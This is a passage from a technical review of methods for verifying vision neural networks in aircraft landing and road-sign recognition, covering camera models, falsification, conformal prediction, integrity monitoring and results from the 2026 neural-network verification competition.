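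They tested this on a simulated braking car and three standard control exercises, none involving an aircraft. The computed limits on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. In the exercise of balancing a pole on a cart, a better way of dividing up the starting states also reduced the undecided share from 21.88 to 8.18 per cent.

But a model with one image per state produces the same image on a clear morning as on a hazy one. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) raises this objection and returns to a model that can generate many images for each state. Geng and colleagues gained some of their tightness by leaving out variation that a safety case has to cover.

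### Searching a simulator for failures

Falsification searches for flights that go wrong by running the simulator directly. *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, by Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues, applies it to a landing system built at the University of Michigan. A neural network finds the runway, conventional software locates the corners by matching the image with stored pictures, and a conventional controller flies the aircraft. The matching step alone would be very hard to express in a form that a verifier can process, but falsification only has to run it.

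The search tool, Breach, chooses starting conditions and disturbances and checks whether the simulated flight breaks any of five requirements on speed, descent rate and position. The researchers simulated the last 800 metres of the approach to one runway at Ann Arbor, without wind. The speed requirement may be too strict, because recordings of two real flights also broke it. The researchers attribute this to imperfect measurements and rough limits.

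In the first test, the controller received the true position, with errors added until Breach found a failure. The system tolerated errors of up to 6.5 metres sideways and 15 per cent in distance. The camera's average errors were much smaller, at 0.28 metres sideways and 4.4 metres in distance. Breach found no failure when the camera was in use and the aircraft started on the glide slope.

That result does not prove that there are no failures, because Breach tried only five samples at each error level. Even if those were five random flights, seeing no failures would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

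The failures it did find are more useful. The team started 441 approaches from a grid of positions up to 10 metres off the glide slope, sideways and vertically. The system coped with sideways deviations from −6 to 7 metres with perfect position data, but only from −4 to 6 metres with the camera. In the worst cases, the aircraft swung so much that the runway left the picture, and the vision software stopped giving reasonable output. A proof about single images could miss this failure because it builds up over many frames.

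### Shadows, haze and worn paint

A proof that uses a camera model holds only for the images the model can produce. In NNLander-VeriF, those images show two white lines on black, without shadows, haze or worn paint. Santa Cruz and Shoukry acknowledge that their model leaves out noise. They defend geometry by arguing that other researchers have only tested learned camera models on samples, whereas a pinhole model is exact for an ideal camera. This is a good argument about perspective, which the geometry gets right from every position, but it doesn't address haze, which can hide the paint without changing the perspective.

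The 2026 framework's guarantee can allow for n flipped pixels anywhere in the image by adding L₂√n to the bound. For the runway markings, allowing for 100 flipped pixels adds about 4 millimetres and could account for chipped paint or the edge of a small shadow. Santa Cruz and colleagues state that the guarantee does not cover a large object in front of the target or an overall change in light.

The corners of the road sign in drawn images differed from those in real images by up to about 3 pixels. The clean pictures of the sign came from averaging ten frames of a tenth of a second each, and an airliner on approach covers roughly 70 metres in that one second. A runway with a different number or different markings would need its own model, training and certificate.

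To measure how well the generator covers the training images, Katz and colleagues calculate the distance from each one to the closest image that the generator can produce. A large distance means that the generator has not learned some feature of the image. But the training images all come from 200 metres of one simulated runway, so even distances of zero would not show that the generator can produce haze, or skid marks farther along the runway. And any distance above zero, however small, leaves the training image outside the proof unless the verifier allows some noise around every generated image.

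Falsification avoids simplified images, but it still relies on images from X-Plane. In the LARD 2.0 experiments, models trained on X-Plane images performed worst on images from other sources.

Another response is to reject images that the camera model could not produce. The 2026 framework includes a check that redraws the target at many poses around the estimate and looks for a match with the camera's picture. If haze hid half the markings, no redrawn image would match, and the system would report no runway instead of a wrong position. The check is exact only if the grid of redrawn poses is fine enough. With the constants behind the published certificates, the steps would have to be smaller than 1 millimetre and 1 degree, which would require more than ten trillion images for the road sign.

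## Statistical guarantees and checks during flight

Statistical methods start from labelled photographs because these can show haze and worn paint even if nobody can write a camera model that reproduces these effects. The methods measure the network's errors on the photographs and use the results to put an upper bound on how often it will be wrong on similar ones. Other checks run during flight and reject individual outputs that look unreliable.

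### Widening the box

Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, use conformal prediction to make a detector's box contain the whole runway, so that the next stage can find all four corners in the crop. The user chooses an acceptable error level α, and the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the detector on n labelled images that played no part in its training.
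2. For each side of each box, record how far that side would have to move outwards to reach the true one.
3. Sort the n values for each side, and take the one in position ⌈(1 − α/4)(n + 1)⌉, rounding up to a whole number.
4. In service, move each side of every predicted box outwards by its value.

With 1,000 images and α = 0.3, the position is 926. If the new image comes from the same population as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. It therefore exceeds the 926th value with a probability of at most 75/1,001, or 7.5 per cent. The box has four sides, so the chance that at least one falls short is at most 30 per cent:

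P(the widened box contains the true box) ≥ 1 − α.

This holds for any detector and any pattern of errors. A variant divides each error by the width or height of the predicted box, so larger boxes get larger margins.

### Results on LARD

The team applied this to two full-size detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, with α = 0.3. They also defined a stricter score, C-mAP, which counts a detection as correct only if the box has a high enough IoU and contains the entire runway.

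| Detector | Ordinary mAP | C-mAP | Score if 80 to 100% of the runway must be inside | Boxes that contain the whole runway | Average margin per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 96.9 | 0.77 | 46.9 | – | – |
| with fixed margins | 92.7 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 77.1% | 8.8 pixels |
| with proportional margins | 96.2 | 55.8 | 82.2 | 75.9% | 12.2 pixels |
| YOLOv6 | 98.1 | 1.31 | 51.9 | – | – |
| with fixed margins | 95.1 | 55.8 | 81.9 | 75.7% | 7.0 pixels |
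| with proportional margins | 96.7 | 52.7 | 81.9 | 73.9% | 9.9 pixels |

Even an accurate detector would get C-mAP scores near zero, because each side of its predicted box falls slightly inside the true box about as often as outside. If the sides vary independently, the predicted box contains the whole true box in only one image in 16. The fourth column shows that the part of the true box left out is often small.

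A C-mAP of 57 could mean that about 24 per cent of the widened boxes cut off part of the runway, not 43 per cent. Suppose the detector reports one box per image, 76 per cent of the boxes contain the whole runway, and the confidence scores are unrelated to which ones do. Precision then stays near 0.76 down the whole ranking and recall reaches at most 0.76, so the score is about 0.76 × 0.76 = 0.58.

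Coverage, the share of boxes that contain the whole runway, was 74 to 77 per cent against a target of 70. The target assumes the worst case, in which no two sides of a box fall short on the same image. Coverage would be 73 per cent (0.925⁴) if the four sides failed independently, and 92.5 per cent if they always failed together.

Fixed margins reduce IoU most for distant runways, which look small in the image. For YOLOv5, they add about 21 pixels to the width and 14 to the height of every box. Adding them to a box that exactly fits a 20-by-20-pixel runway lowers its IoU with the runway from 1 to 0.29, and any exactly fitting square box less than about 42 pixels wide ends up below 0.5. This probably explains why the ordinary score drops more with fixed margins than with proportional ones.

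An error level of 30 per cent is far too high for a landing, even in a first stage. A lower level would require larger boxes, but the boxes here grew by only 11 to 16 per cent on average, whereas Daedalean's software tripled the size of its boxes. Zouzou and colleagues warn against very large crops because shrinking them makes the corners harder to locate precisely.

### What the average leaves out

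Guarantees of this kind assume that the detector is fixed in advance and that the held-out images and the new one are drawn independently from the same population (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025, *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*). The guaranteed probability is an average over new images and possible sets of held-out images. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee the same probability for each individual image.

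Suppose one approach in 20 is hazy, and the widened box contains the runway in 99 per cent of clear images but only 20 per cent of hazy ones. Overall coverage is still 95 per cent. Engineers could calibrate the margins separately for hazy images, but they would have to think of haze beforehand and have enough hazy images.

The coverage figures on LARD also count only runways for which the detector reported a box. If it reports nothing, there is no box to widen. Andéol and colleagues address this by calibrating the confidence threshold as well as the margins, dividing the permitted error between the two steps. Their method still assumes that the detector produces enough candidate boxes for every image once the threshold is low enough, which fails if the detector produces none in thick fog.

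### How many images a small error level needs

With n held-out images, the sorted list for each side has only n places. The position in step 3 must therefore satisfy (1 − α/4)(n + 1) ≤ n, which gives

α ≥ 4/(n + 1).

With a thousand images, the lowest possible error level is 0.4 per cent. At that level, the margin for each side of the box is the largest error in the set, so one mislabelled image could enlarge the box on every future landing.

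The factor of 4 comes from dividing the error budget among the four sides of the box. Andéol and colleagues instead use one margin for all four sides, based on the side that falls furthest short. The limit becomes 1/(n + 1), or 0.1 per cent for 1,000 images, but the box may grow on sides that were already accurate.

Neither version comes close to the strictest aviation targets. With separate margins, an error level of 10⁻⁴ needs about 40,000 images, and 10⁻⁹ needs 4 billion. Testing has the same problem, since it takes 3 billion failure-free hours to support a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Conformal prediction assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution, so it can't extrapolate from ordinary errors to ones rarer than any in the data.

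α is also a rate per image, whereas the targets apply to flights. A camera taking six photographs a second takes about 490 as an airliner flies from 6,000 to 280 metres from the threshold. With an error level of 0.4 per cent, an average approach has about two bad boxes. If these are scattered, a tracker can fill the gaps. But the average would be the same if one approach in 250 had a bad box in every photograph and the others had none.

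Errors in successive photographs are far from independent. The aircraft moves about 12 metres between photographs, so at a distance of 3,000 metres the runway appears only 0.4 per cent larger in the second, and whatever caused an error in the first will probably cause one again. Five bad boxes in a row would have a probability of 0.004⁵, or about one in a trillion, only if errors were independent.

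The held-out images have the same problem, because a thousand frames from one landing video provide little more independent evidence than a single frame. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* splits LARD by runway instead of by image because pictures of the same runway are too similar. LARD's synthetic test images show only 79 runways. If only runways count as independent, the lowest level they can support with four separate margins is 4/80, or 5 per cent.

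### Corners that come with an error estimate

A margin calibrated on past images is either fixed or depends only on the size of the box, so it does not account for blur in a new image. The landing system Valentin and colleagues described in 2025 instead estimates the uncertainty of each corner in each image. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* explains why a navigation system needs these estimates.

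The 2026 paper covers a landing system in which a filter combines the camera's position estimate with other measurements, giving less weight to those with higher stated uncertainty. If the uncertainty stated for the camera's estimate is too low, the filter gives that estimate too much weight.

Valentin and colleagues' network produces a map of scores for each corner. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average position, which can fall between pixels. It also outputs a standard deviation σ for each coordinate. Training penalises an error e by the negative log-likelihood, which apart from a constant is

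½(e/σ)² + ln σ.

For an error of 2 pixels, the penalty is 2.0 if the network outputs σ = 1, 1.2 if it outputs σ = 2, and 1.5 if it outputs σ = 4. The penalty is therefore lowest when σ matches the size of the network's typical error on similar images.

On crops from LARD, three versions of the network had mean errors of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, compared with 1.5 to 10.6 pixels for versions with a conventional output layer. They processed 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop. The team examined the uncertainties of one version and found them slightly too small, which raising each σ by about 20 per cent would correct. The loss formula printed in the paper counts the second term twice, which would make σ too small. This may be the cause, unless the formula is a misprint.

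The team chose its validation images at random from LARD's training set, so the network had probably seen most of those runways in training. Errors on new runways may be larger. In 2026, Valentin and colleagues trained a different network on LARD 2.0. Its mean error was 1.6 pixels on its training images and 4.4 on its test images. The median test error was 1.9 pixels, so a minority of very poor results accounts for much of the difference.

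### Checking whether the corners fit together

A network can also report a small uncertainty even when it is badly wrong. To catch this, the 2025 system adapts receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), a check from satellite navigation. A satellite receiver with more signals than it needs can test whether they are all consistent with one position. The four runway corners likewise provide two more numbers than the pose requires.

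The software calculates the best-fitting pose and where the corners would appear from there. It then divides each remaining discrepancy by its σ and sums the squares, with a correction for the fitting. If the errors follow the predicted bell curves, this total exceeds a threshold t with probability e^(−t/2). A threshold of 9.2 gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of good images, or about five per approach at six images a second. If every σ is too small by the amount the team found, the rate rises to about 4 per cent.

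To test the check, Valentin and colleagues simulated one fault, in which the network places the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. They report that the totals for the simulated faults were clearly separate from those for normal images. They do not give a detection rate or break the result down by distance, although distance should matter a great deal. With the LARD 2.0 camera at 3,000 metres, this fault would make the marked far end only about 0.2 pixels too wide, which is hard to notice when the usual uncertainty is 1 pixel.

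Some errors pass the check because they leave almost no discrepancy. In the earlier example, the aircraft is 3,000 metres from the runway and 173 metres up, and the two ends of the runway are 25.6 pixels apart in the image. If the network places both far corners 2 pixels too low, the widths of the two ends do not change. A slightly different height and pitch then fit the corner positions almost perfectly, and the calculated height is about 160 metres instead of 173.

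*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that a fault in some of the points is detectable only if the remaining points are enough to determine the pose. A pose has six unknowns and each corner supplies two numbers, so three corners are enough but two are not. With four corners, the method can therefore cover one faulty corner but not an arbitrary fault in two. Misplacing the far end of the runway affects two corners. Extra points, such as the threshold markings, would help. So would taking the aircraft's orientation from another instrument, because two good corners could then determine the three remaining unknowns.

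Their paper also calculates a protection level, a limit on the pose error that should hold with a chosen probability even if the check has missed a fault. For each coordinate of the pose it is

protection level = g · λ + k · σ.

Here σ is the ordinary uncertainty of that coordinate, and k depends on how small the risk must be. The number λ is the largest discrepancy the check might plausibly miss, and g is the greatest pose error a fault can cause per unit of discrepancy. If the protection level exceeds the largest error the operation can tolerate, the system reports that it is unavailable.

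Satellite operators have years of records on satellite failure rates, but no such records exist for networks that locate runway corners. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues therefore assume that every corner fails independently with the same probability, which is doubtful when haze hides the whole far end of a runway. According to the 2025 paper, the check also weakens as the corner errors become more alike, and it cannot detect a fault if they are perfectly correlated.

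### Monitoring the network's internal features

A network can give a wrong answer on an image that satisfies all the operating limits and resembles the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* therefore separates three kinds of monitor. One checks the operating conditions, another checks for unfamiliar images, and a third checks for signs of failure in the network's internal values or outputs.

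In May 2026, Valentin and colleagues proposed a monitor of the third kind. It uses the 512 recurring patterns they found inside their corner-locating network and sorted into "content" and "style". The network divides a crop into 256 patches, and the monitor combines the network's internal values for them, giving most weight to the patches that determine the corner positions. It expresses the result using at most eight of the 512 patterns. A simple formula then adds up a weight for each pattern present. No pattern can have a negative weight, and the starting value favours rejection, so the monitor accepts an image only if it finds enough of the expected patterns.

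The team tested it on two sets of crops from LARD 2.0, one with the runway inside the crop and one with all four corners outside. A version that used only 34 patterns reached an AUROC of 0.96, meaning a random crop with the runway scored higher than a random crop without it 96 per cent of the time. About 78 per cent of the chosen patterns were "content", compared with 50 per cent for a random choice.

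An alarm with an AUROC of 0.96 can still miss many bad crops. If the scores for good and bad crops follow normal distributions of equal width, a threshold that rejects 1 per cent of the good crops would let through about 44 per cent of the bad ones. Rejecting 11 per cent of the good crops would reduce that to 11 per cent.

The bad crops are also an easy kind of failure to detect, since the corners are not in the picture. The test does not cover a runway half hidden by haze or a taxiway that the network mistakes for a runway. The team also derived the 512 patterns from the network's activity on the test images, so the result does not show how the monitor would handle images not used to build it.

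### Full-size detectors and unusual images

The practical case for both methods is strong because an engineer can add either one to an existing system and measure the effect. Zouzou and colleagues used conformal prediction to widen the boxes of standard detectors with 640-by-640-pixel inputs, without retraining them, while the exact proofs for runway boxes covered older designs with inputs of at most 128 by 128. Conformal prediction also uses the detector's actual errors, including those due to blur or poor contrast. The corner check requires no knowledge of the network's internal design.

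The objection is that the held-out set doesn't represent the image most likely to cause an accident. The conformal guarantee doesn't apply to that image, and the network's uncertainty estimate may be wrong. The consistency check can still catch an error that distorts the runway's shape, which is its main advantage over a calibrated margin.

But a serious error can leave the shape intact. Suppose the network locates the corners of a parallel runway with the same length and width, 300 metres to one side. The corners fit together, the uncertainty can be small, and the internal patterns are those of a real runway, so every check in this section could pass while the aircraft lines up with the wrong runway. About 64 per cent of the images in the 2026 study come from airports with parallel runways, and the team had to paint a small coloured square into the image to mark which one the network should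 find. A rough GPS position would expose this error if it were accurate to well under 300 metres.

The objection rules out using these methods alone to support a rate such as 10⁻⁹. It matters less when a pilot is watching, because a check that catches half of the gross errors halves the number the pilot has to notice. To claim this benefit, a developer needs to know how often the check catches real faults. If a network gave badly wrong corners on one landing in 10,000, collecting 100 natural examples would take about a million landings. Developers therefore have to test the check on invented faults, and the measured detection rate depends on how closely those faults resemble real ones.

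## Traffic signs in the verification competition

An engineer who relies on a proof needs to know how often the verifier is wrong. The main public evidence on this comes from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which has run every year since 2020. Two of its tasks, classifying road signs and detecting objects in small pictures, resemble parts of a car's camera software.

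### Points, penalties and time limits

Every tool receives the same problems, with the network in an ONNX file and the specification in a VNN-LIB file. A network, a specification and a time limit make one instance, and related instances make a benchmark. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes that year's rules, most of which still apply. The time limits within a benchmark can total at most six hours, the tools run on rented computers of equal cost, and participants finalize their settings before the final test problems become public.

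A tool scores 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, scores nothing for an "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Guessing would break even only if 15 out of 16 guesses were right. Earlier competitions also rewarded speed, but since 2025 every correct answer within the time limit has scored the same.

The best tool on each benchmark scores 100, and the others score in proportion to it. The 45 traffic-sign instances therefore carry as much weight as the 1,080 instances of a text-classification benchmark. Penalties can outweigh a tool's correct answers. On that text benchmark in 2026, Ladner and colleagues counted 963 correct answers and 86 penalties for the tool NeuralSAT, which gave it 9,630 − 12,900 = −3,270 points and a score of zero.

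The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but they have no such check for a claimed proof. A tool therefore normally loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. In 2026, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances of a benchmark on vision transformers, a newer type of image network, typically in about a second each. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, or it may have a bug. The benchmark results are not enough to tell which, because the designers had removed most of the images with known counterexamples.

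Two other benchmarks test the tools instead of the networks. SAT ReLU consists of 100 logic puzzles rewritten as networks, 50 with a solution and 50 without, so the organisers know the right answers in advance. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples hidden where the usual search methods tend to miss them. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on SoundnessBench, all on instances where another tool had found a valid counterexample.

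Penalties are a rough guide to a tool's reliability. Vibecheck, which two developers built in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, came second overall in 2026 and solved all 100 SAT ReLU instances. It received no penalties for its 3,108 answers on the main set of benchmarks. By the 3/n rule, that would support an error rate below about one in 1,000 on similar problems. But 1,947 of those answers were proofs, and most of these had no known right answer. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

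### Three networks made of plus and minus ones

In *Architecturing Binarized Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition*, Postovan and Erașcu (2023) designed the networks in the traffic-sign benchmark for devices with little computing power and energy. A binarized neural network restricts its weights, the values passed between its layers, or both to +1 and −1, so each restricted number takes one bit of memory instead of the usual 32.

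Binarization also simplifies the arithmetic. The product of two binarized numbers is +1 if they are equal and −1 if they differ. A processor can therefore compare 64 pairs of bits at once and count the matches, where an ordinary network would need 64 multiplications. If 40 match and 24 differ, the sum of the products is 40 − 24 = 16.

| Image size | Accuracy, German signs | Accuracy, Belgian signs | Accuracy, Chinese signs | Parameters | Size, binarized | Size with 32-bit numbers |
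|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 96.45% | 88.17% | 81.50% | 1,775,264 | 226 KiB | 6,932 KiB |
| 48 × 48 | 95.28% | 87.78% | 83.90% | 905,120 | 114 KiB | 3,533 KiB |
| 30 × 30 | 81.54% | – | – | 1,005,584 | 123 KiB | 3,932 KiB |

All three networks were trained on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a collection of photographs of signs in 43 classes. The most accurate network misclassifies about 450 of the 12,630 test images, and the 30-pixel network misclassifies about 2,300. People misclassify about 150, and an older system of 25 ordinary networks misclassifies about 70.

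Some of the mistakes would matter on the road, such as the networks often confusing "end of speed limit 80" with "speed limit 80". On the Chinese images, they misread "speed limit 80" signs as 30, 50 or 60. The foreign results cover only the classes that exist in the German collection, 23 of 62 Belgian classes and 15 of 58 Chinese ones. A car abroad would also encounter the remaining signs, for which the network has no category.

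Postovan and Erașcu wanted few parameters to make verification easier, but this conflicted with accuracy. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block, cut the 30-pixel network from 1,005,584 parameters to 52,016, but also cut its accuracy from 81.54 to 1.42 per cent, which is worse than picking one of the 43 classes at random. This is probably because the largest of four binarized values is −1 only if all four are −1. If +1 and −1 are equally common, 15 out of 16 blocks become +1, and most of the information is lost.

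Adding batch normalization, which shifts and rescales the values, brought the accuracy back up to 39.55 per cent. The two more accurate networks in the benchmark are larger and use both max pooling and batch normalization. They therefore contain some real-valued parameters, 2,368 in one and 832 in the other.

### Why the jump is hard to bound

A binarized neuron outputs +1 if its input z is zero or more, and −1 otherwise. If a verifier has shown that z lies between −0.001 and 0.001, a ReLU neuron outputs a value between 0 and 0.001, and the straight lines that bound it are 0.0005 apart at z = 0. For the binarized neuron, the upper line has to reach +1 at that point and the lower line −1, so they are 2 apart. Halving the range of z halves the gap for ReLU, but the gap for the binarized neuron stays the same unless the new range excludes zero.

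A small uncertainty in one layer can therefore become a large one in the next. In the 30-pixel network, each first-layer neuron adds 27 pixel values, each multiplied by +1 or −1. Noise of one grey level can move this sum by up to 27, and noise of 15 grey levels by up to 405. A second-layer neuron adds 64 outputs from the first layer. If ten of these could be either +1 or −1, the sum can vary over a range of 20, so the second-layer neuron's output may well be uncertain too.

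Branch and bound can fix the sign of one neuron at a time, but this network has 12,544 binarized neurons in its first layer and 23,328 in its second. The Airbus taxiing classifier, which caused many timeouts under noise, has only about 8,000 ReLU neurons.

The jump also interferes with training, which adjusts the weights by following the slope of the error. The slope of a binarized neuron is zero everywhere except at the jump, so it gives no direction for adjusting the weights. Postovan and Erașcu use a standard workaround in which the software applies binarization when calculating the network's answer but ignores it when calculating how to change the weights.

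The same workaround can help a tool search for counterexamples. A misleading slope only wastes time in that search, because the tool can check every candidate on the real network. A proof must hold for the real network throughout the perturbation set, so it has to account for the jump.

### Many counterexamples and no proofs

The benchmark uses three randomly chosen test images for each network. It tests each image with noise limits of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 grey levels, for a total of 45 instances. At 480 seconds each, the instances take up exactly the permitted six hours.

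Postovan and Erașcu reported in 2023 that four of the seven tools in that year's competition could handle the traffic-sign benchmark. These tools solved between 6 and 36 of the 45 instances, and some of their answers were wrong. In 2026, thirteen tools took part, but only three solved any traffic-sign instances.

| Tool, 2026 | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 36 | 9 | 100 |
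| Vibecheck | 0 | 22 | 23 | 61.1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 1 | 44 | 2.8 |

The tool that received the full score of 100 did not prove any instances. Finding a counterexample counts as a correct answer, so the ranking of tools is fair. The result is still bad for the networks, because each counterexample is an image that the network misreads after a small change.

The individual results suggest that this change can be small. Ladner and colleagues list them by number, without the noise levels, but they seem to form nine groups of five, each covering one image at rising noise. In every group, α,β-CROWN took less time on the later instances, as expected if a larger perturbation set contains more counterexamples. If this grouping is right, α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for one of the nine images at noise 1, for eight at noise 3 and for all nine at noise 5, which is five grey levels, or about 2 per cent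 of the full range from black to white.

α,β-CROWN found 34 of its 36 counterexamples in less than six seconds, but the other two took 246 and 316 seconds. Some of the nine undecided instances may have counterexamples that would take longer than 480 seconds to find. Others may be true properties that no tool could prove.

The 45 instances provide less evidence than 45 independent tests would. A counterexample at noise 1 is also valid at the four higher levels, so one counterexample can settle five instances. Each network is tested on only three images. Even if all three fail at noise 5, the most that can be concluded with 95 per cent confidence is that more than 37 per cent of similar images would fail.

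The highest count was 36 in both 2023 and 2026, but this doesn't show that the tools have made no progress, because the rules for valid counterexamples changed in between and the test images may have changed too. The organisers list benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year as an idea for future competitions.

### When two programs disagree

Because of rounding, two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different sums. Suppose one program calculates a neuron's input as +10⁻⁸ and another calculates it as −10⁻⁸. A ReLU neuron outputs 10⁻⁸ in one program and 0 in the other, which hardly matters, but a binarized neuron outputs +1 in one and −1 in the other.

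A rounding difference that flips one neuron's output can change the network's final answer. In the 30-pixel network, each class score is a sum of 23,328 values of +1 or −1. Suppose that for some image the score for "speed limit 30" is 412 and the score for "speed limit 80" is 410, and that the affected neuron adds 1 to the score for 30 and subtracts 1 from the score for 80. If its output flips, the scores become 410 for 30 and 412 for 80, and the network classifies the sign as an 80. Two tools could then disagree about this image even though neither has a programming error. Such rounding differences may explain some of the wrong answers in 2023.

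Programs also need a convention for the sign of exactly zero, because the usual mathematical sign function returns 0, which a binarized network does not allow. Zeros are not rare. If the 64 values that a second-layer neuron adds were random, their sum would be exactly zero about one time in ten.

One remedy for the 30-pixel network would be to allow only whole grey levels in the specification. All its weights are +1 or −1, so every sum would be a whole number that a computer can store exactly. Cameras record whole grey levels anyway. But the competition's specifications allow every value between two limits, and bound propagation relies on these continuous ranges. A counterexample may therefore contain a pixel value such as 33.7, and the image may no longer be a counterexample when that value is rounded to 34.

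### Stricter rules for counterexamples

Before 2026, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by less than a small tolerance. Suppose a pixel value may be at most 34, and a network fails only at 34.00005. One tool could prove the network robust up to 34, another could submit the image with 34.00005 as a counterexample, and the organisers might have had to accept both answers.

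Since 2026, the input has to satisfy the limits exactly. The organisers run it through a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, and compare the output with the specification:

- If the output breaks the desired condition exactly, the tool gets 10 points. Any tool that reported a proof for the same instance gets a penalty.
- If the output misses breaking the condition by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets 10 points, but the organisers do not penalise tools that reported a proof.
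- If it misses by more than that, the counterexample is invalid and the tool gets a penalty.

The middle category works well for networks whose outputs change gradually, because a rounding error usually changes the output only slightly. It does not help with the 30-pixel sign classifier, whose scores change in steps of 2, so a rounding difference either has no effect or changes a score by far more than 10⁻⁴. A tool could find an image that is a counterexample by its own arithmetic and still lose 150 points because the reference program rounds the other way. None of the three tools received a penalty on the traffic-sign benchmark in 2026.

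The fixed reference program makes a verdict repeatable, but a car would probably run a binarized network with specialized code that compares bits, not with ONNX Runtime on a rented server. The carmaker would have to show that both implementations give the same answers, including at the jumps.

A version of the VNN-LIB format released in 2026 can describe more than one network in the same specification. An engineer could use it to state that a converted network must always agree with the original, which aircraft makers also need to show after conversion.

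### A detector with a 13-by-13 grid

The competition's YOLO benchmark uses a much smaller version of the YOLOv2 detector. The input is a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels, or 8,112 numbers. The network divides the image into a grid of 13 by 13 cells, each covering 4 by 4 pixels, and predicts five boxes per cell. That makes 845 boxes, each described by 25 numbers for its position, confidence and object type.

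The specification requires that, for every permitted change to the image, at least one box still predicts the same object with a confidence above a set threshold. In 2026, no tool found a counterexample to any of the 72 instances.

| Tool, 2026 | Proofs | Undecided |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 66 | 6 |
| Vibecheck | 64 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT | 64 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 50 | 22 |
| SuperSimple | 8 | 64 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that its author entered for comparison. It searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN with fixed and adjustable slopes, and stops without a result if the bounds are too loose. Its eight proofs are therefore roughly what bound propagation achieves alone. The other proofs depend on more elaborate methods, such as branch and bound.

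The form of the specification explains part of the contrast with the sign classifiers. To prove that a sign classifier is robust, a tool has to show that the correct class beats all 42 others, and a single failure gives a counterexample. Showing that one suitable box always survives is enough to prove the YOLO property, and a counterexample has to be an image on which every suitable box fails.

Training also matters. The benchmark's designers trained the detector on deliberately altered images (adversarial training), while Postovan and Erașcu describe ordinary training for accuracy. The detector also uses ReLU and other continuous functions, so its bounds tighten as the input range shrinks.

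The YOLO property is a weak safety requirement. It allows any number of false alarms elsewhere in the picture and does not cover non-maximum suppression. Its published description gives no minimum IoU, so the box might move off the object. The IoU proofs for runway detectors are closer to what the next stage of a vision system needs.

The image also has too few pixels for reading signs on the road. If 52 pixels span a 60-degree field of view, a speed-limit sign 0.6 metres wide is about 0.9 pixels across at a distance of 30 metres. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers that distance in about two seconds.

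### What a competition score measures

A benchmark's difficulty depends only partly on how many input values can vary. The next table gives the 2026 results of α,β-CROWN on four of the competition's vision benchmarks. One is a detector named after CCTSDB, a Chinese collection of traffic-sign images. Another is the taxiing controller, with a learned generator imitating its camera.

| Benchmark | Values that can vary | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
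|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCTSDB sign detector | 2 | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Taxiing controller | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Reduced YOLO detector | up to 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Binarized sign classifiers | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The tool settled every instance with two or four values, consistent with the earlier results for brightness and contrast. The YOLO result shows that proofs are also possible with thousands of values if the network and specification are suitable. This could be a reason to choose a network partly for how easy it is to verify. Binarization saves memory but has so far made proofs harder.

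The competition is useful for finding bugs in tools and for comparing them, for example when a car maker is choosing a verifier. The tool Agate received 955 penalties in 2026, which its author traced partly to a last-minute error in the code that prepared its counterexamples. He has since fixed the error.

The competition results are limited evidence of whether a car can use any of these networks. Participants may tune their tools to particular benchmarks, so the tools could perform worse on a new network. The sign benchmark also leaves out the detector that finds the sign, and pixel noise is a poor model of dirt, fog or a sticker.

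Like the Airbus classifier's specification, this specification treats all errors alike. For a 30 km/h sign, a manufacturer could instead ask for a proof that no higher speed limit outscores the correct class. With the German signs, that would require six comparisons instead of 42.

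## Road signs under weather, wear and deliberate tampering

In the competition benchmark, noise can change each pixel of a sign independently, but weather and wear change many pixels together. When a leaning post tilts a sign by three degrees, thousands of pixel values change, some from white to black, but the angle alone determines all of these changes. As with a moving aircraft, raising the noise limit enough to include the tilted picture would not help, because it would also include pictures of other signs.

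### Writing wear and weather as sets

Some real changes in a sign's appearance can be written as short formulas. In the table, x₀ᵢ is the original value of pixel i, t ranges from 0 to some limit, and the counts are for a 30-by-30 colour crop.

| Change | New value of pixel i | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Even fading or thin haze | (1 − t) · x₀ᵢ + t · w, where w is a pale colour | 1 |
| Blur | (1 − t) · x₀ᵢ + t · bᵢ, where b is a blurred copy | 1 |
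| Rotation | the original picture's value at a rotated position | 1 |
| Moving and turning the camera | the original picture's value at a position given by perspective | up to 6 |
| Covering a 5-by-5 square | anything inside the square, x₀ᵢ outside it | 75, for each of 676 positions |

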